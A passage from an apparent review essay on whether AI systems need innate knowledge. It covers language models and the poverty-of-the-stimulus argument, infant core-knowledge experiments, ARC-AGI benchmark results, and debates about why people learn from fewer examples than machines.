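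Other critics say that a good model of people should be unable to learn impossible languages at all. Futrell and Mahowald respond that people may not meet this standard. In a 2003 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. However, brain scans suggested that they processed the two differently, since activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased with accuracy only for the real rules.

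The more closely a model's biases match human languages, the less it looks like an unbiased learner. Kallini's result therefore helps empiricists argue against nativism only if those biases are general ones that happen to suit language. Futrell and Mahowald suggest one candidate, a bias towards links between things that are close together, which would be useful for many kinds of data. A rule that requires counting four words ahead goes against this bias.

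Studies of word order have had similar results. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs", and in a sample of 576 languages about 82% order such words in a way that reflects how their meanings combine. People also prefer these orders in made-up languages, even if they have only heard one modifier at a time. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tested whether language models do the same. They trained models of three sizes on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, after rewriting every phrase that combined modifiers of different types, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" or "two dogs". The models preferred the human-like order in 70% to 76% of 150 test items.

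One proposed explanation is that learners put words closer to a noun the more strongly they associate them with it, as with "fluffy" and "dogs". This predicted the models' choices barely better than chance. The models' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", while people's is usually strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". The models also went through their text 40 times. So a general learner can arrive at a human preference without direct evidence, but perhaps not in the way people do.

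### "Refuting Chomsky" and the replies

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a paper that circulated in 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models are the best theory of language we have. He held that we should judge theories by how well they predict, and that no linguist's grammar predicts nearly as well as a large model, which makes very few grammatical errors. Because the models work without innate grammar or a sharp division between grammar and meaning, he argued, linguists should give up both ideas.

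The linguist Roni Katzir replied that language models are poor theories of human language. Katzir argued that a model's probabilities don't separate whether a sentence is grammatical from how likely anyone is to say it, whereas speakers can recognize that a bizarre sentence is grammatical. Models also fail to explain why languages share the constraints they do, Katzir added. Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla later tested models on exceptions to the island rules. "What will Selim sell his car and?" is impossible, but "What will Selim wash and sell?" is fine because the question removes the same thing from both halves. Models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did hardly better than chance on such sentences.

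Katzir has the stronger argument about explanation. A system can predict sentences extremely well without explaining why English speakers accept one and reject another, and Piantadosi still hasn't explained syntactic islands. But Piantadosi's evidence counts against the view that learning from text could never produce grammatical language.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between the two. They think that models really do learn grammatical structure, and that linguists still need theories to describe it. Their most original argument is that a learner can generalise well without a restricted set of options. Theorists used to assume that a learner capable of representing almost any pattern would memorise its examples and generalise badly. Universal grammar was one way to restrict the options. But very large networks, which could easily memorise their training data, often generalise better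 than smaller ones. They could adopt strange rules, but they tend to settle on simple ones. Children might still be born with strict limits on the grammars they can consider, but nativists can no longer argue that every successful learner must have such limits.

The article appeared with 25 commentaries, and not everyone accepted that it was a compromise. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz called its centrism "an illusion". Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics", arguing that they are statistical models of strings of words, while human language is built from hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answered that what a learner receives doesn't determine what it can represent. Children hear only a stream of sound, but they can represent more than sounds.

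Futrell and Mahowald concede more to the nativists on the data gap. They accept that a form of the poverty argument is "still alive", because models don't learn from the same amount and kind of language as children. But they see no evidence that built-in grammar is the main thing missing, and they expect better general learning methods to close the gap. They add that nativists have never produced a working learner to compare with a language model. This is a fair complaint, but no empiricist has built a machine that learns English from only as much of it as a child hears, either.

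### What is left of the argument

The strong claim no longer looks tenable as a claim about what text can teach. When Yang and colleagues gave their test to GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, it scored over 90% on each of the nine kinds of sentence, including the questions that the small models had failed. A nativist can reply that the argument was always about what speakers know, and that a machine might produce the right sentences without knowing grammar as people do. That may be true, but a nativist who makes this reply can no longer use the argument to predict what a machine can say.

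Nobody has proved or refuted the weak claim. General learners can learn part of the disputed grammar from the amount of language a child hears, which is more than many nativists expected, but they remain well behind children. Catching up might require innate grammar or a better general method that nobody has found yet. The failures of the models tested so far don't show which.

Even if the weak claim is right, and no child could learn English from 20 to 70 million words without innate grammar, it applies only to learners who get that few words. An engineer can supply a model with 15 trillion, and in English the extra text has been enough. Futrell and Mahowald note that models do best in languages with internet-scale text, and most of the world's languages have far less. In those languages the engineer's position is closer to the child's, except that the model can start with what it has already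 learned from English.

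## What critics say a mind must start with

Nativists think children are born with more than grammar. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that infants also have "core knowledge" of a few subjects, which later learning builds on. In an email that Marcus quoted in 2018, Spelke listed six core systems, for objects and their motions, agents and their goals, social beings, approximate number, the layout of places, and the shapes of things. Spelke doubted that there were many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to know which one to use.

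Several critics of deep learning think that machines need something like core knowledge and that training on more data is a poor way to get it. Researchers can test this, because core knowledge is specific enough that they can build it into a system, leave it out, or design a puzzle around it.

### The baby and the drawbridge

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long babies look at different events. A baby who sees the same event over and over loses interest, then looks longer when something changes. If babies look longer at an impossible event than at a similar possible one, researchers infer that the impossible event went against their expectations.

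In 1987 Renée Baillargeon used this method to test whether babies know that a hidden object still exists. Babies aged three and a half or four and a half months watched a screen swing up from a table and down flat on the far side, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Baillargeon then placed a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. The older babies looked longer at the impossible swing, as did the younger babies who had lost interest quickly during the first part.

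The babies had already grown bored with the full swing, so a taste for novelty would have made them prefer the shorter one. Baillargeon also ran the experiment without the box, which made both movements possible, and the babies no longer preferred the full swing.

The main doubt is that looking time shows that babies noticed a difference but not how they understood it. In 1999 Susan Rivera and two colleagues argued that babies may look longer at the full swing because there is more movement to watch. Other critics pointed out that babies sometimes prefer to keep watching a familiar event they haven't quite finished with, which would also make them look longer at the full swing. Baillargeon's control without the box counts against both explanations, but such preferences can change with babies' age and how much they have already watched, so psychologists still argue about it. Babies also don't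 usually search for a fully hidden object until they are about eight months old, so they can't yet do much with whatever they know at four months.

Even if the babies did expect the box to stay put, they could have learned this. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 850 hours of experience by three and a half months. Newly hatched chicks provide a cleaner test. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a single object, which the chicks treated as their mother, and then hid it behind one of two screens. The chicks went to the screen that was big enough to hide it, although they had never seen one object hide another. So, at least in chickens, brains can come with some grasp of hidden objects.

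### Ten things to build in

Marcus and LeCun debated whether AI needs innate machinery at New York University on 5 October 2017. Marcus proposed ten things to build in, drawing partly on Spelke's work. Three concerned the format of thought: structured representations, operations on variables, and a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular instance of it. The others, mostly about the world, included objects and their uses, places and paths, cause and effect, and weighing benefits against drawbacks. LeCun told the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus later decided that the list should have included time, and perhaps other people's intentions.

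One item was translational invariance, the ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears, which convolution builds in. LeCun himself concluded in his 1989 paper on convolution that generalisation improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". His two positions are compatible, because a bias can be very helpful when data is scarce without being necessary. Networks without convolution have since learned to recognise images well from larger datasets.

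Marcus also claimed AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that added chess and the Japanese game shogi, as evidence for nativism, because it kept the built-in tree search and nativists had long said that minds need innate machinery for trees. This is weak evidence, since a tree of chess moves has little in common with the structure of a sentence, and Marcus himself doubted that people are born with AlphaZero's kind of search. His better argument was that a small set of built-in parts may be enough for board games but not for anything else. A program that could handle both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems.

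DeepMind built such a program, MuZero, two years later. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games. DeepMind didn't give it the rules, and it learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves. But it kept both convolution and tree search. In terms of Marcus's formula, DeepMind had removed much of the innate knowledge but not the innate algorithms.

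### Physics, psychology and growing up

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made the most influential case for core knowledge in AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people understand the world through an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology, both present early in infancy. One of their examples was a network that learned to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. It did well, but it needed at least 100,000 examples to learn about towers of two to four blocks. It could also answer only that question, whereas people can say which way the tower will fall or what would happen if someone bumped the table. Lake and his colleagues suggested that people run a rough simulation in their heads, much as a video game does. Intuitive psychology lets a baby expect a person to take the shortest route to a goal.

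Their paper describes what a learner should have early on, and they deliberately leave open whether it is innate. An engineer could accept all its claims about physics and psychology and still try to have a system learn both through training.

Tenenbaum (2026) takes a more nativist line in *Language Is Not All You Need*, arguing that brains can, from the start, model the world and use those models to choose actions. A mouse can find its way around and handle objects with a brain a thousand times smaller than ours and no huge collection of training data. Tenenbaum contrasts this "growing up" with "scaling up", which starts with simple pattern learning in the hope that everything else will emerge. The essay cites GPT-5.2 as evidence that scaling produces uneven minds. The model got a perfect score on a hard contest for high-school students in December 2025 but less than 75% on one for third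 and fourth graders.

Tenenbaum's alternative uses a language model only to translate a sentence into a small program that describes the possible situations. A separate procedure then works out which situations are likely. Tenenbaum proposes this as a way to build AI that thinks like people. The essay gives little support to a forecast that scaling will fail, since Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing" for anyone with a trillion dollars.

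### Learning about objects from video

If a network with no built-in idea of objects can learn that hidden things still exist, at least one part of core knowledge need not be innate in a machine. In 2022 Luis Piloto, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind tested a model with objects built in. The model, PLATO, received each object already separated from the background and tracked over time. After as little as 28 hours of computer-generated video, it showed signs of surprise when objects vanished or passed through each other. A similar network without separate objects did much worse. The result was good evidence for the first item on Marcus's list.

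Three years later Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested a model that had no built-in objects. V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with parts hidden. It has to predict the missing parts, but only in its own summary code, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. To test it, the researchers borrowed the infant method:

1. V-JEPA receives the start of a clip and predicts the code for what comes next.
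2. The researchers compare this prediction with the code for what actually happens, and count the difference as surprise.
3. They do this for a possible clip and a matching impossible one. The model is right if the impossible clip is more surprising.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, where guessing would score 50%. The test covers object permanence and whether objects keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Untrained networks of the same design scored close to chance, so the result came from the training. A model that predicted individual pixels also scored close to chance, which suggests that it matters what a network has to predict. Even a version trained on about a week of video did better than chance. The clips in IntPhys are matched so that simple features, such as the amount of movement, don't give the answer away, which answers the kind of objection that Rivera raised about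 babies.

V-JEPA scored much lower on two other tests, at 66% and 62%, and had trouble with events that depend on how objects interact, such as collisions. In 2025 some of the same researchers released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex scenes. Most models then available performed at chance, while people got nearly everything right. So a machine can learn from prediction that objects persist, but what the models of 2025 had learned did not reliably carry over to more complex scenes.

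In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and two colleagues asked how much a network could learn from what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a head camera that a boy called Sam wore for part of each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to give matching codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words that didn't go together. To test the network, they gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from Sam's videos.

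| Network | Correct choices out of four |
|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's video and speech | 61.6% |
| Same, with the speech matched to the wrong frames | 26.7% |
| CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |

The second row shows that the network depended on receiving words at the right time. On clean photographs of objects that were not from Sam's home, its score fell to 34.7%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. Some psychologists have proposed that children need special assumptions to learn words, such as that a new word refers to a whole object. This network had no such assumption built in. However, it received typed words instead of sound, the test covered only 22 common categories, and its visual part used convolution. The result shows that simple links between sights and words can support much of noun learning, but it provides very little evidence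 about learning physics or understanding other minds.

### Puzzles for people and machines

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only core knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. He wanted people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so that a score would reflect how well they deal with something new.

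Here is a small puzzle of this kind, made up for illustration. Numbers stand for colours and dots for the background.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test

3 3 . .     3 3 . .     7 . 7 .     . . . .     2 . 8 8
3 . . 5  →  3 . . .     . . . 4  →  . . . 4     . . 8 .  →  ?
. . . 5     . . . .     7 . . 4     . . . 4     2 . . 2
```

In the first example, the rule could be to keep the 3s, to keep whatever is on the left, or to keep the most common colour. The second example rules all of these out, because it keeps the two 4s on the right rather than the three 7s. But the 4s touch each other and the 7s don't. If touching squares of one colour form an object, the rule is to keep the largest object, and the answer to the test is the three 8s. Someone who doesn't think in terms of objects will find it hard even to state this rule.

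Language models did badly for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, an early version of o3, also from OpenAI, reached 75.7%. Chollet's team has since released two harder versions of the test. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests, links the 2024 jump to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. It credits much of the progress in 2025 to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution and repeatedly improves it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest results for the second and third versions.

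| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder puzzles from March 2025 | 24.03% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions, from March 2026 | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup (December 2026) |

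Building core knowledge in by hand has had modest results. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. The score is impressive for the price but far below 91%.

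### Was the missing piece vision?

Most language models receive an ARC grid as a string of symbols, row by row. This makes it harder to tell which cells touch, which the solver needs to notice. In the second example above, the two 4s that touch are four places apart in the string, while two of the separate 7s are only two places apart. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) therefore treated each grid as a picture. They trained a network with only 18 million weights solely on ARC puzzles, then briefly trained it again on the examples in each new puzzle before it answered.

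They added the visual biases in stages. With almost none, the network solved 26.8% of the first version's puzzles. Giving it each square's position in two dimensions, instead of its place in a line, raised this to 43.0%. Processing small patches of neighbouring squares together raised it to 45.4%, and moving the grids around during training raised it to 48.3%. When they also varied the size of the grids, the network reached 54.5%. A combination of several networks got 60.4%, about the same as the average person in an earlier study (60.2%).

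These experiments show that visual biases can more than double a small network's score. They are weaker evidence that language models did poorly because they lacked such biases. Hu and colleagues' own comparison includes a system built on the language model Grok 4 that scored 79.6%. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that a model did worse when it was simply given the grids as images instead of text. The small network also scored only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, so its visual biases were not enough for the harder puzzles.

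The biases that helped also contain much less than core knowledge does. They make a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears and whatever its size, but they don't include the idea of an object. The network had to learn that idea from 400 puzzles, with about 1,000 extra examples of each. An empiricist could accept all of these biases, and one of them was on Marcus's list.

### Games without instructions

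ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Tenenbaum means by modelling the world. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of games that again rely only on core knowledge. On each turn, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with first-time human players, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

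People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored below 1% in the spring. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that models often identified an action's local effect but fitted it into a false theory of the game. This looked like the kind of gap critics had predicted.

It closed within months. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models identify which parts of the grid were objects, write the rules of the game as a program, and check the program against what had happened so far. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its weights. But people supplied the method, including the instruction to look for objects.

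GPT-6 Astra needed less help, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It wrote its notes on each game in a compact algebra it had invented, listing objects, positions and planned moves.

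The software around the model explains only part of Astra's result, though Constantin (2026) attributes the result to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The software adds memory, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of memory tripled GPT-5.6's scores. That only raised them from 13% to 40%, so Astra itself must have been much better than GPT-5.6. The software contains nothing about objects, space or goals, which also matters for the argument about innateness.

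Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds symbolic models of the world, which Marcus had recommended for nearly a decade. Marcus was probably right that such tasks require symbolic models. But the 2017 debate with LeCun was about whether engineers have to build that ability in, and there is no sign that anyone wrote Astra's algebra for it. The present evidence therefore favors LeCun on that question, though this could change because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works.

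### The gaps that remain

Machines have acquired object permanence in simple scenes by predicting video, and they solve puzzles based on core knowledge through a mix of training, long reasoning, refinement and better memory. Built-in structure helped, but most of it was general, such as attention, convolution or a place to keep notes. These results are evidence against the view that AGI won't arrive until engineers hand-code a child's starting knowledge. They don't show that children learn that knowledge, because before Astra played its first game, it had been trained on far more text than any child has read.

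Memory is still a weak point for AI models. Faisal reports that in December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's setup but 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%. People played without special equipment, though they can remember from one moment to the next.

The games are also more predictable than most real situations because, as ARC Prize notes, the same action always has the same effect and every game has a fixed goal. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust Astra's world models are, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize is planning a fourth version for early 2027 that will require coming up with new ideas as well as discovering existing rules. None of the three existing versions tests much of Spelke's third system, the understanding of social beings, and a grid of coloured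 squares can't show whether a machine would know what to do with a real box behind a real screen.

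## Why people need fewer examples than machines

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies such as Tesla and Waymo have trained their driving systems on more driving than anyone could do in a lifetime. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people seem to be far more sample-efficient than machines at many tasks besides language. Nativists can explain this by saying that people start with knowledge that machines lack. But people might instead have a better learning algorithm, richer senses, bigger brains or more experience to draw on, and what machines would need to catch up depends on which explanation is right.

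### Twenty hours or sixteen years

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the gap between people and machines is enormous. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work. Patel thinks the same is true of office skills. AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for something like polishing a Word document. A model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task.

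The size of the gap depends on what counts as practice. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving system, which is about 333 million hours at 30 miles an hour. If every waking hour counts as practice, a 16-year-old has had about 90,000 hours of it.

333 million ÷ 20 ≈ 17 million

333 million ÷ 90,000 ≈ 3,700

If the system learned from all those miles, it had 17 million times as much experience as the teenager got from driving lessons, but only 3,700 times as much as the teenager got from their whole life. Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even after counting the teenager's earlier life. The system might have needed less data than it had, but a company that already has the data has little reason to test this.

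Machines can learn some narrow skills from very little data. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot learned to serve bread from videos of people serving it. The robot succeeded half the time after about 7 minutes of video and 95% of the time after 30 minutes. When the same network learned from 30 minutes of a person steering the robot by remote control, it succeeded only 65% of the time, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount.

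### Games without the usual clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed at a video game depends on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew it in several versions that hid familiar clues but kept the layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

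| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures filled the empty space, hiding where one could walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects became plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

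In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the clues hidden, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The researchers tested whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at by giving smaller versions to a program that learns from reward and started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network used convolution, which tends to treat similar patterns the same way.

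But prior knowledge doesn't explain all of people's speed. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 inputs, which took just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million. At that rate, the 20 minutes people needed with all those clues hidden is about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed for an easier game. These players did still know that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves could hardly finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

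The experiment doesn't show where people's knowledge came from, though some of it, such as knowing that keys open doors, must be learned. Dubey and colleagues point out that the clues whose removal hurt people's play most, about objects and similarity, are the ones infants grasp earliest. This fits the idea of core knowledge, but people have also had the most time to practise whatever they learned first. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In a game with a visible princess and hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

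### A program that starts with objects and goals

Instead of taking knowledge away from people, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave it to a machine. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects that move in certain ways, affect each other when they touch, and determine who wins. It then works out the particular rules:

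1. EMPA compares possible sets of rules by how well they predict what has happened so far.
2. It looks for informative experiments, which usually means making two kinds of object touch for the first time.
3. It uses the most probable rules to simulate the results of possible moves.
4. It chooses moves that lead towards winning, towards a useful step such as reaching a key, or towards an experiment.

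In symbols, the probability of a set of rules θ, given the observed states *s* and actions *a*, is

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

EMPA starts by treating all sets of rules as equally probable, so it can choose between them only by how well they predict what it observes. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets, but 125 observations would be enough to find the right one if each ruled out half of the remaining sets. A single collision can rule out more than half, because EMPA assumes that the same kind of collision always has the same effect.

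The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, in which every object was a coloured block. Their measure of efficiency rewarded completing more levels and needing fewer steps. EMPA did better than people on about two thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. A standard deep network trained by reward was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on Zelda, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps. The network took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

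*Learning to Play* (2026) explains why such networks learn slowly. They start with random weights and no model of the game, so they must sample many situations before they can judge which are good. They also learn in small steps to keep training stable. A program that can predict what its moves will do needs fewer real attempts and can change goals easily. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could pursue a new goal with little or no extra practice, and that this requires planning with a model of the game.

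EMPA had two big advantages over a person looking at a screen. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and the games were written in the same language as its hypotheses, so the right rules were nearly always among its options. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work when the hypotheses match the games less closely. Their result shows that a machine with suitable starting knowledge, good exploration and good planning can learn as quickly as people. They don't claim that engineers must build this knowledge in, and they leave open how people get it.

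### What evolution might have supplied

If people learn quickly because evolution gave them knowledge, machines could catch up by getting the same knowledge from engineers or from training. The chicks that expected a hidden object to be behind the larger screen are good evidence that evolution can supply some knowledge. Patel doubts that it supplied much, because the human genome is far too small to store the weights of a large network. He thinks evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, and people acquire the equivalent of weights during their lives.

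That account could suit either camp, depending on whether the innate objectives are general or, like a drive to watch faces, domain-specific. The small game that took people under a minute gives some evidence that drives matter. It rewarded players only at the end, so standard programs that learn from reward were too slow to finish it. The program that succeeded got an extra reward for curiosity. It still needed 4 million inputs, so such simple curiosity is not enough to explain human speed.

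There is less evidence that brains have a better way of adjusting their connections. The writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that researchers have proposed many learning rules a brain could plausibly use, but none has beaten backpropagation. Human brains also look much like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new mechanism. However, these rules are only guesses at what the brain does, so the brain's own method could still be better. If it is, somebody will have to discover it, because companies can't get it by buying more data.

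Training can give a model a general bias without teaching it facts about any subject. Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that a language model learned about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster if it first practised predicting abstract patterns on a grid, each produced by a different hidden rule. This worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text. The patterns contain no words, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to work out a rule from examples. The gain is tiny compared with the gap between people and machines, but evolution might have given people many biases like this one.

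### Senses, choices and size

Children see and hear far more than the words people say to them. In 2024 LeCun estimated how much data a four-year-old has received through the eyes, assuming 2 million nerve fibres, 10 bytes per second for each, and 16,000 waking hours:

2 million × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This estimate of the data received through the eyes is over 50 times the size of a training text of 10 trillion tokens. It assumes that each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes per second, but measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits, which would reduce the ratio to about seven. Much of what the eyes receive is also repetitive. Gwern points out that someone looking at a computer screen receives a lot of data and learns little from most of it.

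People who are blind or deaf provide the strongest evidence against the idea that the senses are the main reason people need fewer examples than machines. Patel notes that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, even though deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people. If the senses were the main reason, adding images and sound to a model's training should sharply reduce how much text it needs, but according to Gwern, it has not made much difference.

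Choosing what to learn could in principle save a great deal of data. Someone can find a number between 1 and 1,000 with ten well-chosen questions of the form "Is it higher than 500?", but might need hundreds of random ones. Gwern doubts that children choose this well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. EMPA, however, needed good choices, and failed to win many of the games when the researchers made it explore at random. Its choices were good because it started with the knowledge that objects matter and that contact between them is informative, so choosing well may depend on prior knowledge rather than replace it.

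The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts the largest AI models at about 5 trillion weights. Larger networks learn more from each example, so perhaps machines only need to grow. Patel answers with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is a language model's prediction error, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. The DeepMind group estimated *α* at about 0.34 and *β* at about 0.28. If a company splits its computing budget between weights and data in the best way, A/N^α is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as B/D^β. With infinitely many weights, A/N^α would disappear. B/D^β could then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total error,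 so the amount of data could shrink by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, which is far too little to close a gap of thousands or millions.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that companies keep training models in the usual way. In an essay written mostly in 2024, Gwern proposes instead training a network with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The size of the adjustments to the weights would repeatedly rise and fall during training. Gwern expects the large adjustments to push the network out of solutions based on memorised examples and the small ones to let it settle into more general solutions.

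Small networks sometimes do something similar. In what researchers call grokking, a network trained on simple arithmetic may memorise all its examples and fail on new ones, then begin to solve the new ones after much more training. This can take hours even on a toy problem, and nobody has tried Gwern's method on a huge language model. Critics also object that networks can learn general solutions smoothly, without memorising first, if their training properly discourages large weights. To test the method with less computing power, Gwern suggests checking whether it makes small models improve faster on the hardest arithmetic problems. If the method works at full scale, machines could approach human efficiency through size and a new training schedule, without any innate knowledge of objects or grammar.

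### Does a lifetime of learning close the gap?

Others argued in 2026 that most of the gap disappears after accounting for what people already know. On this view, a teenager who takes driving lessons is adding a small skill to many years of learning about roads, objects and other people, while a network often starts from nothing. The redrawn games and EMPA support this view. Known methods could supposedly close much of the remaining gap, above all by letting a machine learn a simulator of its surroundings and practise inside it.

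Such methods have had some successes. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself during training. EfficientZero V2 (2024) beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of about two hours of play on each. But it scored about 100 on Private Eye, which requires long exploration and has a human benchmark of about 70,000. The simulated practice also requires extra computation for each real example.

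Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. He proposed comparing the person instead with a general learning program that had spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books before getting 30 hours of driving practice. He argued that no existing program would drive as well as a person after this training. If one could, he reasoned, companies would have used it, since that would have been much easier than what they did.

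This is a good reply to the claim that prior experience explains everything, although nobody has run the experiment. Companies might also have avoided such a program because it would be too big for a car's computer. The other side conceded that a few ideas are still missing but expected them to resemble existing methods, whereas Byrnes expects a much better algorithm that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes also objected to leaving simulated practice out of the comparison. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had played only 100 of them on a real board and imagined the rest, it would still have practised far more than any person. People also spend waking time on imagined practice, and usually pay less attention to their surroundings while they do it. An engineer who is short of real data can reasonably ignore imagined games, but someone comparing a machine's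 learning algorithm with a brain's should count them.

Patel objects instead that machines still need a lot of data for each new skill after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. If pretraining has already given a model the background that people have, a lack of background can't explain why it needs so many more lessons. This is the strongest part of Patel's case, but the hiring of hundreds of experts doesn't show that a model needs that many, only that companies find them worth paying for. As Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of uses, so inefficient training can still be very profitable.

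### Pretraining and evolution

People and language models both learn slowly at one stage and quickly at another, but there are two ways to match up the stages.

| Learner | Slow stage | Fast stage |
|---|---|---|
| Human species | Evolution | One person's lifetime |
| One person | Childhood and education | Learning a new task |
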